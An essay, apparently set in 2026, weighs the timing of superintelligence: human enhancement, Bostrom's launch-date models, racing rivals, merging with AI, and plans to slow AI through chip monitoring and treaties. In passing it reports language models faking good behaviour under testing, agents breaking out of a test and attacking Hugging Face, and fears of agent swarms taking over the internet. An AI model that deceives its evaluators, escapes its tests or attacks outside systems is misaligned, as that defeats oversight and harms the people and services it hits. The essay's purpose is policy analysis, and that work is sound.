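Enhanced people would have human motives, but people with human motives have started wars. Benson-Tilsen compares the danger to giving a three-year-old an adult's strength without an adult's self-control. Companies can select for IQ because psychologists can measure it, but no comparable test exists for wisdom. People who knew they were the most intelligent alive might become overconfident, and if the first of them formed a close community, they might all make the same mistakes about AI.

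A reader of Benson-Tilsen's post *New cause area* (2026) fears "unaligned" humans as much as unaligned AI, and suggests giving people free cognitive enhancement only if they also accept moral enhancement. But nobody has a reliable method of moral enhancement, and whoever ran such a program would have to decide which morals to promote. Another reader worries that genes for intelligence also cause mental illness. Benson-Tilsen answers that high IQ generally goes with less mental illness, apart from a slight link with autism.

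His better answer is that if many parents used enhancement, their children would differ in character as much as other children do, and some would be wise as well as brilliant. That is plausible for gains within the normal human range, but less reassuring for people far beyond it, because no one knows what such minds would be like. Waiting for many parents to use enhancement would also take longer, since few will use a new and expensive method at first.

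Unlike a superintelligent AI, an enhanced person would still depend on other people, work at roughly human speed and be unable to copy themselves. So a badly motivated enhanced person would probably be easier to stop than a badly motivated superintelligence. Whole brain emulation, however, would remove the limits on speed and copying.

### Consent and access

No child can consent to the way its parents chose its genes, and choosing among healthy embryos adds little physical risk. But if hundreds of genes were edited, the first children would suffer from any mistakes. If their parents and governments had created them to solve alignment, they might also grow up under heavy pressure to do it, though many would surely prefer to do something else. Benson-Tilsen recognises this problem and wants parents to choose for the good of their own children, with no pressure to have children for humanity's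 sake.

Critics responding to *New cause area* on the effective altruism movement's forum object that its proponent would not control how people used the technology. One points out that when a group has seen another as genetically inferior, discrimination and atrocities have usually followed. This critic imagines one country embracing enhancement while its neighbor bans it, then treating that neighbor as inferior. Another critic regards the subject as eugenics and wants the movement to condemn it.

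Benson-Tilsen replies that enhanced children would vary too much for a clear line to separate them from anyone else, and that enhancement should be cheap and legal for everybody. Wide access would reduce the danger of a genetic elite. But the most powerful methods would probably be expensive at first, and in the race with AI, the earliest children matter most. If governments waited until every family could afford enhancement, access would be fairer, but enhancement would come too late on even more timelines.

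## When would building quickly be better than waiting?

Building superintelligence quickly is better for the people alive today if waiting would do little to make it safer. On simple assumptions, a year's delay is worthwhile for them only if it cuts the chance that everyone dies by more than about three-quarters of a percentage point. Someone who also cares about future generations should accept a much longer delay for a much smaller gain in safety.

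### The case for speed

About 62 million people die each year. Superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing, so people could die because of a delay even if AI never causes a disaster. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Bostrom (2026) replies in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody builds it. He compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

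Medical trials would take years even with superintelligent help, but that doesn't weaken the argument for building quickly much. If treatments arrive ten years after superintelligence, delaying superintelligence by a year still delays the treatments by a year.

Supporters of building quickly also argue that a superintelligence could help governments avoid wars and defend against engineered diseases. It might find ways to enhance adults that human researchers would need decades to discover. And if careful developers wait, less careful ones may build it first.

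### What a year of waiting costs

If superintelligence would end ordinary deaths, and only people now alive count, a year's delay would mean 62 million deaths, or roughly 0.75% of the world's 8.2 billion people. The delay would then be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of everyone dying by more than about 0.75 percentage points. Lowering the chance from 20% to 18%, for example, would save 164 million lives on average, compared with the 62 million lost to the delay.

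Counting every death equally makes sense here because everyone who lived to see superintelligence would gain a very long life. If it added only 20 years to each life, people who died during the delay would each lose those 20 years. The average person has about 40 years left today, so universal death would take 60 years from them. The break-even would then fall from 0.75 points to 0.25. Longer gains would raise it towards 0.75 but never above, because each extra year adds equally to both losses.

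Bostrom's equations also allow for impatience and for a better quality of life. A year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than

(*m* + *ρ*)(1 − *p*) − (*m*₁ + *ρ*)/*q*

Here *p* is the chance of catastrophe if the launch happens now, and *m* is today's death rate. The death rate after a successful launch is *m*₁, which Bostrom sets at about 0.07% a year, the rate for healthy young adults in rich countries. The discount rate *ρ* is how much less people value a year of life for each year they have to wait for it, and *q* is how many times better life becomes. The table uses *p* = 10%.

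| Discount rate | Quality of life afterwards | Fall in risk that justifies a year's delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | Same as today | 0.6 points |
| None | Twice as good | 0.6 points |
| 3% | Same as today | 0.3 points |
| 3% | Twice as good | 1.8 points |
| 3% | Ten times as good | 3.1 points |

Discounting the future can favor either waiting or building quickly. If superintelligence only makes life longer, impatient people care less about the extra centuries and are more willing to wait. If it also makes life much better, they want that life to start soon.

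Many experts think the danger is large enough to make waiting worthwhile. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's estimate of a 20% chance of catastrophe and Amodei's of 10–25%. Amodei's figure covers anything that goes "really quite catastrophically wrong" for civilization, including outcomes that don't kill everyone. At a 20% risk, waiting a year breaks even if safety research lowers the risk by 0.5 percentage points with no discounting, or by 1.5 points with a 3% discount rate and a doubled quality of life. That means removing between 3% and 7% of the danger. This is not a demanding target, but nobody has measured whether the danger is falling, or how fast.

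### Bostrom's waiting times

Bostrom's most striking result comes from comparing an immediate launch with never launching at all. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, it increases life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97%. This doesn't mean that a 97% risk would be acceptable. Hardly anyone faces a choice between now and never, and if waiting makes the launch safer, a later launch can be much better than either.

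Bostrom therefore uses his next model to find the best launch date. In it, the danger shrinks by a fixed percentage each year while people keep dying of other causes. The best time to launch is when another year of safety research would save fewer lives than would be lost by waiting. Most of the resulting waits are under ten years. Long waits occur only when the initial risk is high and safety progress is fairly slow, because fast progress soon removes most of the danger and very slow progress saves too few lives to justify waiting.

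These waits are too short, however, because the model overstates how many people would die early on. Bostrom turns 40 remaining years of life into a constant death rate of 2.5% a year. At that rate, about 205 million people would die in the first year, more than three times the real number. Most people alive today will die decades from now, so far fewer would die during a short wait. The table shows the best wait recalculated with a death rate of 1%, which roughly allows for today's population growing older during the wait. The calculation assumes that the danger shrinks by a tenth each year and that future years of life count as much as present ones.

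| Risk if launched now | Bostrom's best wait | Best wait with a 1% death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None |
| 20% | 8 months | 8.6 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 17 years |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 22 years |

Correcting Bostrom's death rate matters less for impatient people who expect a much better life. With a 3% discount rate, a doubled quality of life and a 20% risk, the best wait is about a year and a half using the corrected rate, compared with no wait using Bostrom's.

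Bostrom advises developing AGI quickly, then pausing before deploying it widely, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth." He expects a burst of safety progress once researchers can study the actual system. In his main scenarios, the danger falls by 70% a year for the first 0.3 years after AGI exists and by 25% a year for the next year. Over those 16 months, the danger would fall by nearly half. Five years of research before AGI, at 5% a year, would reduce it by only 23%, so it is better to reach AGI quickly and pause then.

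That advice depends on the size of the burst, which Bostrom assumed rather than measured. Having the real system would surely help, but a dangerous AI might behave well during tests and cause harm later. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that language models have already faked good behavior in some early experiments. Even the tests in Bostrom's model could not reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. A developer would also need to be able to stop, but Bostrom thinks the leading company is only a few months ahead, which is less time than many of the pauses he recommends.

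A medical breakthrough before superintelligence would make waiting less harmful. Bostrom argues that if ageing slowed by 90% within five years, 50 more years of safety research would do less harm than ten years of waiting does now. In a comment on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader objects that he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is. This is a serious gap, because governments could slow the development of superintelligence while companies used existing AI for medicine.

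### Whose interests count?

People would choose different launch dates depending on their age and health. Bostrom expects the death rate after a successful launch to match that of a healthy 20-year-old today, so launching a year earlier would not improve such a person's chance of surviving that year. For someone with terminal cancer, an early launch may be the only hope of survival. Bostrom argues that a policy that gives extra weight to the worst off should favor an earlier date, because old, sick and poor people have less to lose and less time to wait.

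He rejects the idea that people gain little from living beyond 70, because old age would no longer mean illness and loneliness. He cites a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 or over would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life for excellent health.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, calls such a push for speed abhorrent. He thinks most people would refuse a life of 1,000 years if it came with even a 1% chance of human extinction. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. Consent matters when the people taking the risk want different things. But people would also die during a long delay, and some of them might have preferred the gamble, so a vote would have to cover both the risk of extinction and the deaths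 from waiting.

Readers on LessWrong also objected that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have risked everything on tiny chances of immortality, and humanity might not have survived. Another objection was that death is not the worst possible outcome, because an AI that obeyed a few powerful people could leave everyone else in permanent servitude. Bostrom's equations don't include this possibility. Including it would justify a longer wait if more research made servitude less likely, but research that only made AI more obedient might not reduce that risk.

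Bostrom replied that this isn't his all-things-considered view of ethics. He was working out what follows from caring only about people now alive, and he writes that the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

### Future generations

Bostrom's best-known earlier argument favours reducing the risk of extinction over moving quickly. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimated that each second of delay in colonising nearby galaxies could mean losing the chance of 10²⁹ human lives, if computers could run human minds. Because galaxies last for billions of years, a short delay would still lose only a tiny fraction of the possible future lives, whereas extinction would lose all of them. Bostrom concluded that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years.

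At that exchange rate, a year's delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by one ten-millionth of a percentage point. For people now alive, the required cut was about 0.75 points, several million times as much. No plausible correction to the death rate or the discount rate could close a gap that large.

Bostrom already wrote in 2003 that someone who cares mainly about existing people should put more emphasis on speed, since those people have to survive long enough to benefit. His 2026 paper works out that case and leaves future generations for later work, so it does not simply reverse his earlier position.

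Most people probably hold a view somewhere between the two. A comment on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* cites a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which participants did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked directly. Another commenter replied that governments plan for nuclear waste and climate change many decades ahead. Both points are fair, but the distant future matters here even if people value it only modestly. Anyone who thinks extinction is even twice as bad as the deaths of everyone now alive should accept a year's delay for about half the reduction in risk that they would require if they counted only those deaths.

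### Is extra wealth worth the risk?

Superintelligence might also make people much richer. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Charles Jones, the economist behind the model of invention described earlier, calculates how much danger that wealth would justify. He supposes, for illustration, that AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% risk of extinction for each year of use.

People should stop using the AI when a year of life becomes worth more than ten years' consumption, since 10% divided by 1% is ten. In the United States, the usual estimates value a year of life at about $250,000, or six times average consumption. As people get richer, each extra dollar matters less to them and a year of life is worth more to them. How quickly this happens depends on *γ*, which measures how fast extra consumption loses its value.

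| *γ* | Best length of use | Consumption afterwards | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 1.27 times | 2% |

If the risk is 2% a year instead, people should not use the AI at all in any of these cases, because a year of life is already worth more than five years of consumption.

When *γ* is 2 or more, even infinite wealth adds only a limited amount to well-being and can't justify a large risk. But Jones finds that if AI also makes people live longer, they may reasonably accept much larger risks, because the benefit and the possible loss are both years of life. The best argument for building AI quickly is therefore that it could improve medicine. Great wealth would add little for people who are already comfortable, but more for the very poor, who on this model should accept greater danger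 to escape poverty.

### Less careful rivals

A careful developer can make the world less safe by waiting. Suppose its superintelligence would carry a 10% risk of catastrophe, a rival's would carry 30%, and the rival has a 20% chance of finishing first. The total risk is 14%. If the careful developer spends another year on safety, its own risk might fall to 8%, but the rival's chance of finishing first might rise to 35%. The total risk would then be about 16%.

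This works only if the developer is more careful than its rival and the rival would not wait as well. Every developer has an incentive to believe that it is the more careful one. Racing can also make the rival less careful, which is not included in the sum. If the rival waited too, and its risk fell from 30% to 24%, the total would fall to about 11%.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) models two countries deciding whether to build AI quickly or pause. When the danger is high enough, pausing is in each country's own interest. At lower levels of danger, the leader may pause while the country behind keeps going because it sees a chance to overtake. So a rival is a good reason to hurry only if the danger looks small enough for the rival to risk building.

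Safety research can also tempt people to launch sooner. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) finds that it could be rational for humanity to accept risks of a few percent, and that selfish people who want to survive should accept even higher risks. If safety research lowered the risk to a level such people would accept, they might launch an AI they would otherwise have held back.

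### Merging with AI

Some technology leaders hope to avoid a contest between people and AI by merging the two. Sam Altman wrote in 2017 that merging was probably the best outcome people could hope for, and Elon Musk founded the implant company Neuralink partly to help people keep up with AI. If human brains were part of the most intelligent systems, people might continue to guide those systems.

Today's implants do not make anyone more intelligent, and even with a perfect connection between brain and AI, the AI would keep improving while the brain stayed much the same. If the two contributed equally at first and the AI then became 100 times more capable, the brain would contribute about 1% of the total. A company with competitors would be tempted to remove the person if waiting for human decisions slowed the system down.

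People would also need to trust an AI before merging with it, because an AI connected to someone's brain might change what that person wants. Merging therefore can't replace alignment. Fast AI development also makes useful implants less likely to arrive in time.

### Leaving problems to superintelligence

Enhancement has a similar timing problem. A superintelligence might well make adults more intelligent within a few years, but people who want enhancement before superintelligence want it to help make superintelligence safe. Enhancement that came from a superintelligence would arrive after humanity had taken the main risk. It would still be a great benefit, and Bostrom suggests it could help people understand a world that AI had transformed.

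Waiting for human researchers to do it would mean many deaths, though. The previous section described a 38-year halt to let people born through iterated embryo selection finish their doctorates. At today's rate, about 2.4 billion people would die in that time, equal to 29% of those now alive. If only existing people count, the halt makes sense only if the danger today is above roughly 29%, even if the enhanced researchers eliminated it completely. Yudkowsky thinks it is far higher, so for him the wait is worthwhile. Amodei's estimate of 10–25% is too low to justify the halt, unless future generations also count. A middle course would be to use AI well short of superintelligence to speed up work on enhancing adults.

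In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that some of the problems people often expect an aligned superintelligence to solve will arise before it does, and that some opportunities to deal with them will close early. Unlike a puzzle in physics, defense against an engineered disease can't wait for superintelligent help if weaker AI has already helped someone make the disease. Small armed drones could be another early danger. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that one insect-sized drone for every person on Earth would fit inside a large aircraft hangar.

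Preventing the concentration of power is the clearest case of an opportunity that could close. Dictators currently depend on soldiers and officials who can abandon them. If loyal AI replaced those soldiers and officials, dictators would not need anyone's support, and the AI could preserve their values indefinitely. A superintelligence that obeyed such a ruler would not help anyone remove that ruler. Countries and companies with a temporary lead could also claim resources in space before others realised how valuable they were.

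*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* therefore recommends starting on these problems now, even if AI turns out to be easy to align. Developing AI faster would bring its benefits sooner, but it would leave less time to pass laws against automated coups or build defenses against new weapons. A pause after AGI exists would give back some of that time, if nobody had already used the AGI to seize power.

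## Could AI development be slowed for long enough?

The United States and China could probably slow AI development by a year or two if both governments wanted to, because only a few companies can make the chips it needs. A ten-year delay would require an agreement that outlasts several governments, enforced with monitoring tools that aren't ready yet. Raising a generation of enhanced researchers would take almost forty years, and an agreement is very unlikely to last that long.

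### How much time would each plan need?

A company that slowed down on its own would gain hardly any time. Kokotajlo asked an audience of about 100 people, roughly 40% of them from leading AI companies, how far ahead of its rivals a company would be when it fully automated its research. He also asked how much of that lead it would give up for safety. Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026) ("Canaan, doomsday or total dictatorship?") reports that the typical answers were three months and a third of the lead.

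| Plan | Delay |
|---|---|
| The leading company slows down alone | About 1 month |
| Amodei's proposal for the whole industry | 1–2 years |
| The AI Futures Project's Plan A | About 10 years |
| Strict limits on chips while algorithms keep improving (a critic's estimate) | 15–30 years |
| A halt from 2028 until people born through iterated embryo selection have doctorates | 38 years |

Developers could use even a few extra months to improve security and test their existing models. Amodei thinks a year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the danger. The longest delay in the table comes mostly from the twenty years children take to grow up.

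### Plan A

The most detailed proposal is *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. It describes what its six authors think governments should do, which they call Plan A, rather than what they expect to happen. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) report that the authors see a 5–20% chance that governments will adopt Plan A or something like it.

ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」* ("Avoiding AI-driven ruin requires a US–China agreement") summarises the schedule:

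| Period | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2029 | The United States and China agree to stop training new models for a while. People keep using existing ones. |
| 2030–2035 | Companies train better models, up to the level of top human experts. |
| 2035–2039 | AI stays at that level while people and AIs work on alignment. |
| From 2040 | If alignment has succeeded, governments relax the limits and AI advances to superintelligence. |

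AI companies would have to publish their research, though not the models themselves. This would let outsiders check how a company trains its AI and what values it puts in. It would also help companies in other countries catch up, so that no small group controlled the only very powerful AI.

Plan A would still allow very fast economic growth. In the scenario, the US economy grows by about 85% in 2032–33, and only 8% of Americans have paid work by 2036–37. A "citizen's dividend" replaces lost wages. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* puts the dividend at $25,000 a person in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035, a 64-fold increase. The plan caps economic growth at one doubling a year, so the economy could at most quadruple in that time. The dividend rises faster because the plan ties it to the production of computing power.

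The same post gives reasons for not going more slowly. Agreements collapse, countries may cheat, and better algorithms will eventually let small groups train dangerous AI. Other risks, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, also add up during a long wait. But Plan A would let the pause continue if alignment were still unsolved in 2040.

Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if governments adopt the plan. He supports it because he thinks every alternative is worse.

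The schedule's biggest problem is now its starting date. Without the deal, AI fully automates AI research in 2030 in the scenario. But in November, Lifland and Brendan Halstead, who co-wrote the plan, forecast with their colleagues that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. If they are right, a deal in 2029 would come too late.

### How would each country check the other?

Neither government would trust the other, so Plan A relies on tracking chips. Astral Codex Ten describes three steps:

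1. The two countries take joint control of new chips. They order the few companies that design and make AI chips to supply only licensed customers, and send inspectors to the factories.
2. They locate existing chips. Most are in enormous data centers that are hard to hide, and sales records help to trace the rest. The authors expect to find 98.5%.
3. They move the chips to licensed data centers, where inspectors from the other country install monitoring equipment and check that nobody has tampered with it.

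The equipment has to show, for example, that a data center is serving customers rather than secretly training a stronger model. Rodriguez and Cox estimate the initial cost at less than $10 billion, with monitoring adding 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data center. That is cheap compared with the hundreds of billions companies spend on data centers every year.

The equipment for monitoring data centers during a pause isn't ready. Astral Codex Ten estimates that it would take one to two years, and *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) describes the engineers working on it as a small group. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026) concludes that if governments agreed to pause training today, they would probably have to enforce it with inspectors and satellites and close data centers entirely. Monitoring would let the data centers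 reopen. A pause that began before the equipment was ready would therefore be much more expensive, because businesses would lose the AI they already use.

Better equipment would not settle every dispute. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* describes the 1963 negotiations over a complete ban on nuclear tests, in which the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Inspections were needed because instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but they were also an opportunity to spy. The treaty that followed did not ban underground tests. Inspecting AI data centers poses the same problem, because a check thorough enough to rule out cheating might also reveal commercial or military secrets.

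### Is Plan A realistic?

Semafor compares the plan to a fairy tale in which world leaders put aside politics and greed, though it also notes how much growth the plan allows. In *Superintelligence soon*, Pethokoukis (2026) thinks the economic argument is weak and that one absurd premise is enough to discredit such a scenario. Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* that it is still good to recommend the right policy to people who will probably ignore it. That is a fair defence of publishing the plan, but governments also need a fallback in case the plan fails.

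China might have good reasons to agree to a slowdown. Its companies are behind, so an enforced tie would suit it. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader objected that a deal could be good for China but bad for its leaders, who would lose power over a much richer population. Another replied that those leaders could lose far more if the United States built superintelligence first. The second argument seems stronger, but only if Chinese leaders believe superintelligence is close.

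Other readers doubted that regulators could control research. One imagined an Indian company publishing a vague account of a new training method that makes its AI slightly smarter. By the time a small American agency had investigated, several rivals would have copied the method and nobody would want a diplomatic crisis over it. This reader thought such regulation could at most halve the pace of progress, and proposed destroying advanced chip factories and the machines that equip them, so that rebuilding the industry would take 10 to 20 years even if the agreement collapsed.

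One of the plan's authors replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better. His main worry was that 100,000 hidden chips would matter much more in a world with few other chips. The reader answered that spies would probably find them and that chips wear out after about five years. Physical equipment is easier to inspect than ideas, but governments would have to be much more frightened than any are today before they would destroy their own chip industries.

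Some critics also think Plan A moves too fast. They prefer the scenario's "Plan S", which halts development of more capable AI for at least several years. Its rule is simpler because inspectors don't have to judge how capable an AI can safely be. But if the agreement collapsed after three years, researchers under Plan A would have had better AI to help with alignment during that time. Which plan is better depends largely on whether researchers could trust that AI's work on alignment.

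### Does human enhancement have a part?

Plan A leaves out human enhancement. When a reader asked why even Plan S didn't include it, one author said he thought it less important than others did. He said enhanced people might build superintelligence faster, and brain implants might make some users slightly insane. He also expected the subject to provoke hostility, and thought it would be almost impossible to raise everyone's intelligence by three standard deviations, or 45 IQ points, within 30 years.

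The reader replied that humanity should use the extra time for enhancement, and that more intelligent people might find ways to delay superintelligence further. Both positions are consistent. A new generation of researchers is of little use to someone who expects top-expert AI to solve alignment in a few years, but it is one of the few sources of help for someone who wouldn't trust that AI.

Genetic enhancement would come too late on Plan A's schedule. A child conceived when the deal begins in 2029 would be about ten when superintelligence arrives, so only a method for adults could help by then. But kman, who co-wrote the earlier proposal for editing adults' genes, said in the same discussion that the proposal had been far too optimistic. The method would need major breakthroughs in editing and in delivering the edits to the brain.

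### What AI companies have proposed

In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one becomes necessary, according to Fortune (2026). Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, were among them. The signatories said no company could risk slowing down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

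Amodei went further on 12 September, having become more worried after OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share code. He feared that within six to 12 months a swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. The Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026) describes his plan, in which companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, the US government would let companies coordinate on safety without breaking competition law, and democracies would seek an understanding with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to giving evaluators that access.

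Altman promised to admit evaluators too, and Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Hassabis agreed with the direction but said the details needed work. But the cryptographer Whitfield Diffie said in *Experts doubtful if AI race can be slowed down* (Das, 2026) that people who think they can control the speed of development are deluding themselves. AFP's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026) quotes Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic, as saying that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly.

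The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* quotes Amodei as saying that companies should take enough time to make each model safe and have outsiders confirm it. He did not ask them to stop training models, and Anthropic released stronger ones two months later. That is consistent with his essay, but it shows how little companies would have to do to follow it. Christiano wants a real pause until security and alignment have improved.

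Limiting the computing power that companies use for research may be more practical than a complete pause. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give an example in which a company cuts the share of its computing power that it uses to make AI more capable from 66% to 20%, and uses 51% to serve customers. They think thorough audits could keep the error in such figures to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat.

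Under Greenblatt's rule, cutting the company's computing power for this research to 30% would slow its pace to roughly 58% of what it was (0.30^0.45). If AIs running on the same chips did all the research, the pace might fall to 30%. But OpenAI's total computing power has grown about fourfold a year, and at that rate the smaller share would provide as much as before within about ten months. A lasting slowdown would need a limit on the amount of computing power, not just the share used for this research.

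### What would shorten a slowdown?

One of Plan A's authors estimates a 35–40% chance that the deal would dissolve or become badly weakened within five years, with each about equally likely. If the risk stayed constant, the chances over longer periods would be:

| Time since the deal began | Still working well | Still in existence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 83% | 92% |
| 10 years | 39% | 66% |
| 38 years | 3% | 21% |

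The risk might fall once the two countries got used to cooperating, but it might also rise, because cheating will probably become easier as training keeps getting cheaper. If a country hid 1.5% of its chips and algorithms became three times as efficient each year, those chips could do as much in under four years as all its chips could at the start. According to the paper, a secret project would need more than a decade to become a serious danger. By this rough measure, the hidden chips would take that long to catch up only if algorithms improved no more than about 1.5-fold a year.

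Plan A's openness makes this harder, because a secret project could use everything that other companies publish. Plan A argues that companies will invest less in new algorithms if rivals get them for free. One reader says that Romeo Dean, a co-author, has accepted that slowing algorithmic progress will depend mostly on regulation. That seems right, since having a new method even a few months before rivals can be worth a lot of money.

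Theft could end a slowdown sooner. If a company pauses and someone steals its best model, the thief can continue from where the company stopped. Plan A would limit the connections out of data centers so tightly that copying a model over the network would take decades, a protection that today's companies lack.

Chips would also accumulate during a pause. Kokotajlo warns that if a deal failed, companies might resume the race with 10 or even 100 times as much computing power. If AI chip sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, as they have recently, a hundredfold increase would take about five years. Under Greenblatt's rule, that increase would make progress eight times as fast as before the deal.

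The proposed answer, called "mutually assured compute destruction", is to make sure each country could destroy the data centers built since the deal if the deal collapsed. This would work best in the first years. By 2036, when AI does most of the work in the scenario, destroying those data centers would wreck the economy, so a government that broke the deal might bet that nobody would dare to do it.

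Investors will press companies to keep going, especially now that Anthropic has sold shares to the public. Rival states are another obstacle, but perhaps a smaller one than American companies suggest. Kokotajlo argues that Chinese progress depends largely on American progress, so slowing the United States would slow China too. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. This would probably work for a year or two, but over a longer period China could do more of its own research.

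### What would lengthen it?

The limited chip supply is the best reason to think a long slowdown is possible. Factories that make advanced chips depend on machines from a single Dutch company, so governments could limit the supply for many years without having to find every researcher. Existing chips will also wear out, and a secret project could hide its chips more easily than it could replace them.

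Public opinion would also help. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an AP-NORC poll from October in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. But many people dislike AI because they worry about jobs or electricity, and Plan A would leave 92% of Americans without paid work within about eight years of the deal. A slowdown that protected jobs would win public support more easily.

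A serious accident might change politics faster than arguments would. In Shapira's interview *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who run the AI security company Gladstone AI, say a treaty is unrealistic because the US Senate would have to ratify it. They expect Trump and Xi to make an emergency agreement to pause AI development after an AI causes mass deaths, for example by cutting off power to 93 million people for a month. A US president can make such an agreement without the Senate, but a successor can abandon it, as happened with the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, which the United States left after less than three years.

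Relying on an accident to prompt a slowdown in time would be risky. The attack on Hugging Face led to promises but no binding limits, and the first much larger accident could be one that people can't recover from. Even if an accident served as a useful warning, governments would have little time to develop monitoring equipment. The Harris brothers want the United States to have its enforcement tools ready before then.

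### How short timelines affect the race

A three-month lead in AI matters very little if superintelligence is thirty years away, but if AI is about to make research ten times as fast, the same lead will soon be equivalent to two and a half years of progress at today's pace. People who expect this speedup have more reason to want a slowdown, but also more reason to fear falling behind. War on the Rocks points out that a country expecting a small lead to give it a lasting advantage would have no incentive to accept monitoring, although the country behind would welcome it.

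Whether the leading government would agree to a slowdown depends largely on whether it thinks it could control what it built. If it expects to lose control, it has no reason to win the race and can best protect itself by making sure nobody wins. A government that expects to keep control may see a treaty as giving up the greatest military advantage in history. Evidence about alignment could therefore affect the chance of an agreement more than another early forecast. It could also make the race worse, if leaders concluded that they could safely build superintelligence themselves but could not safely leave it to a rival.

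Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, are unsure whether a slowdown would do more good than harm. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, they still recommend developing verification tools and extending the American lead over China to gain time. Developing the tools makes sense on almost any timeline, because they are cheap and take a year or two to build. Extending the lead is riskier. It would give American companies more room to slow down, but China might respond by racing harder, and the United States might decide it no longer needed a deal.
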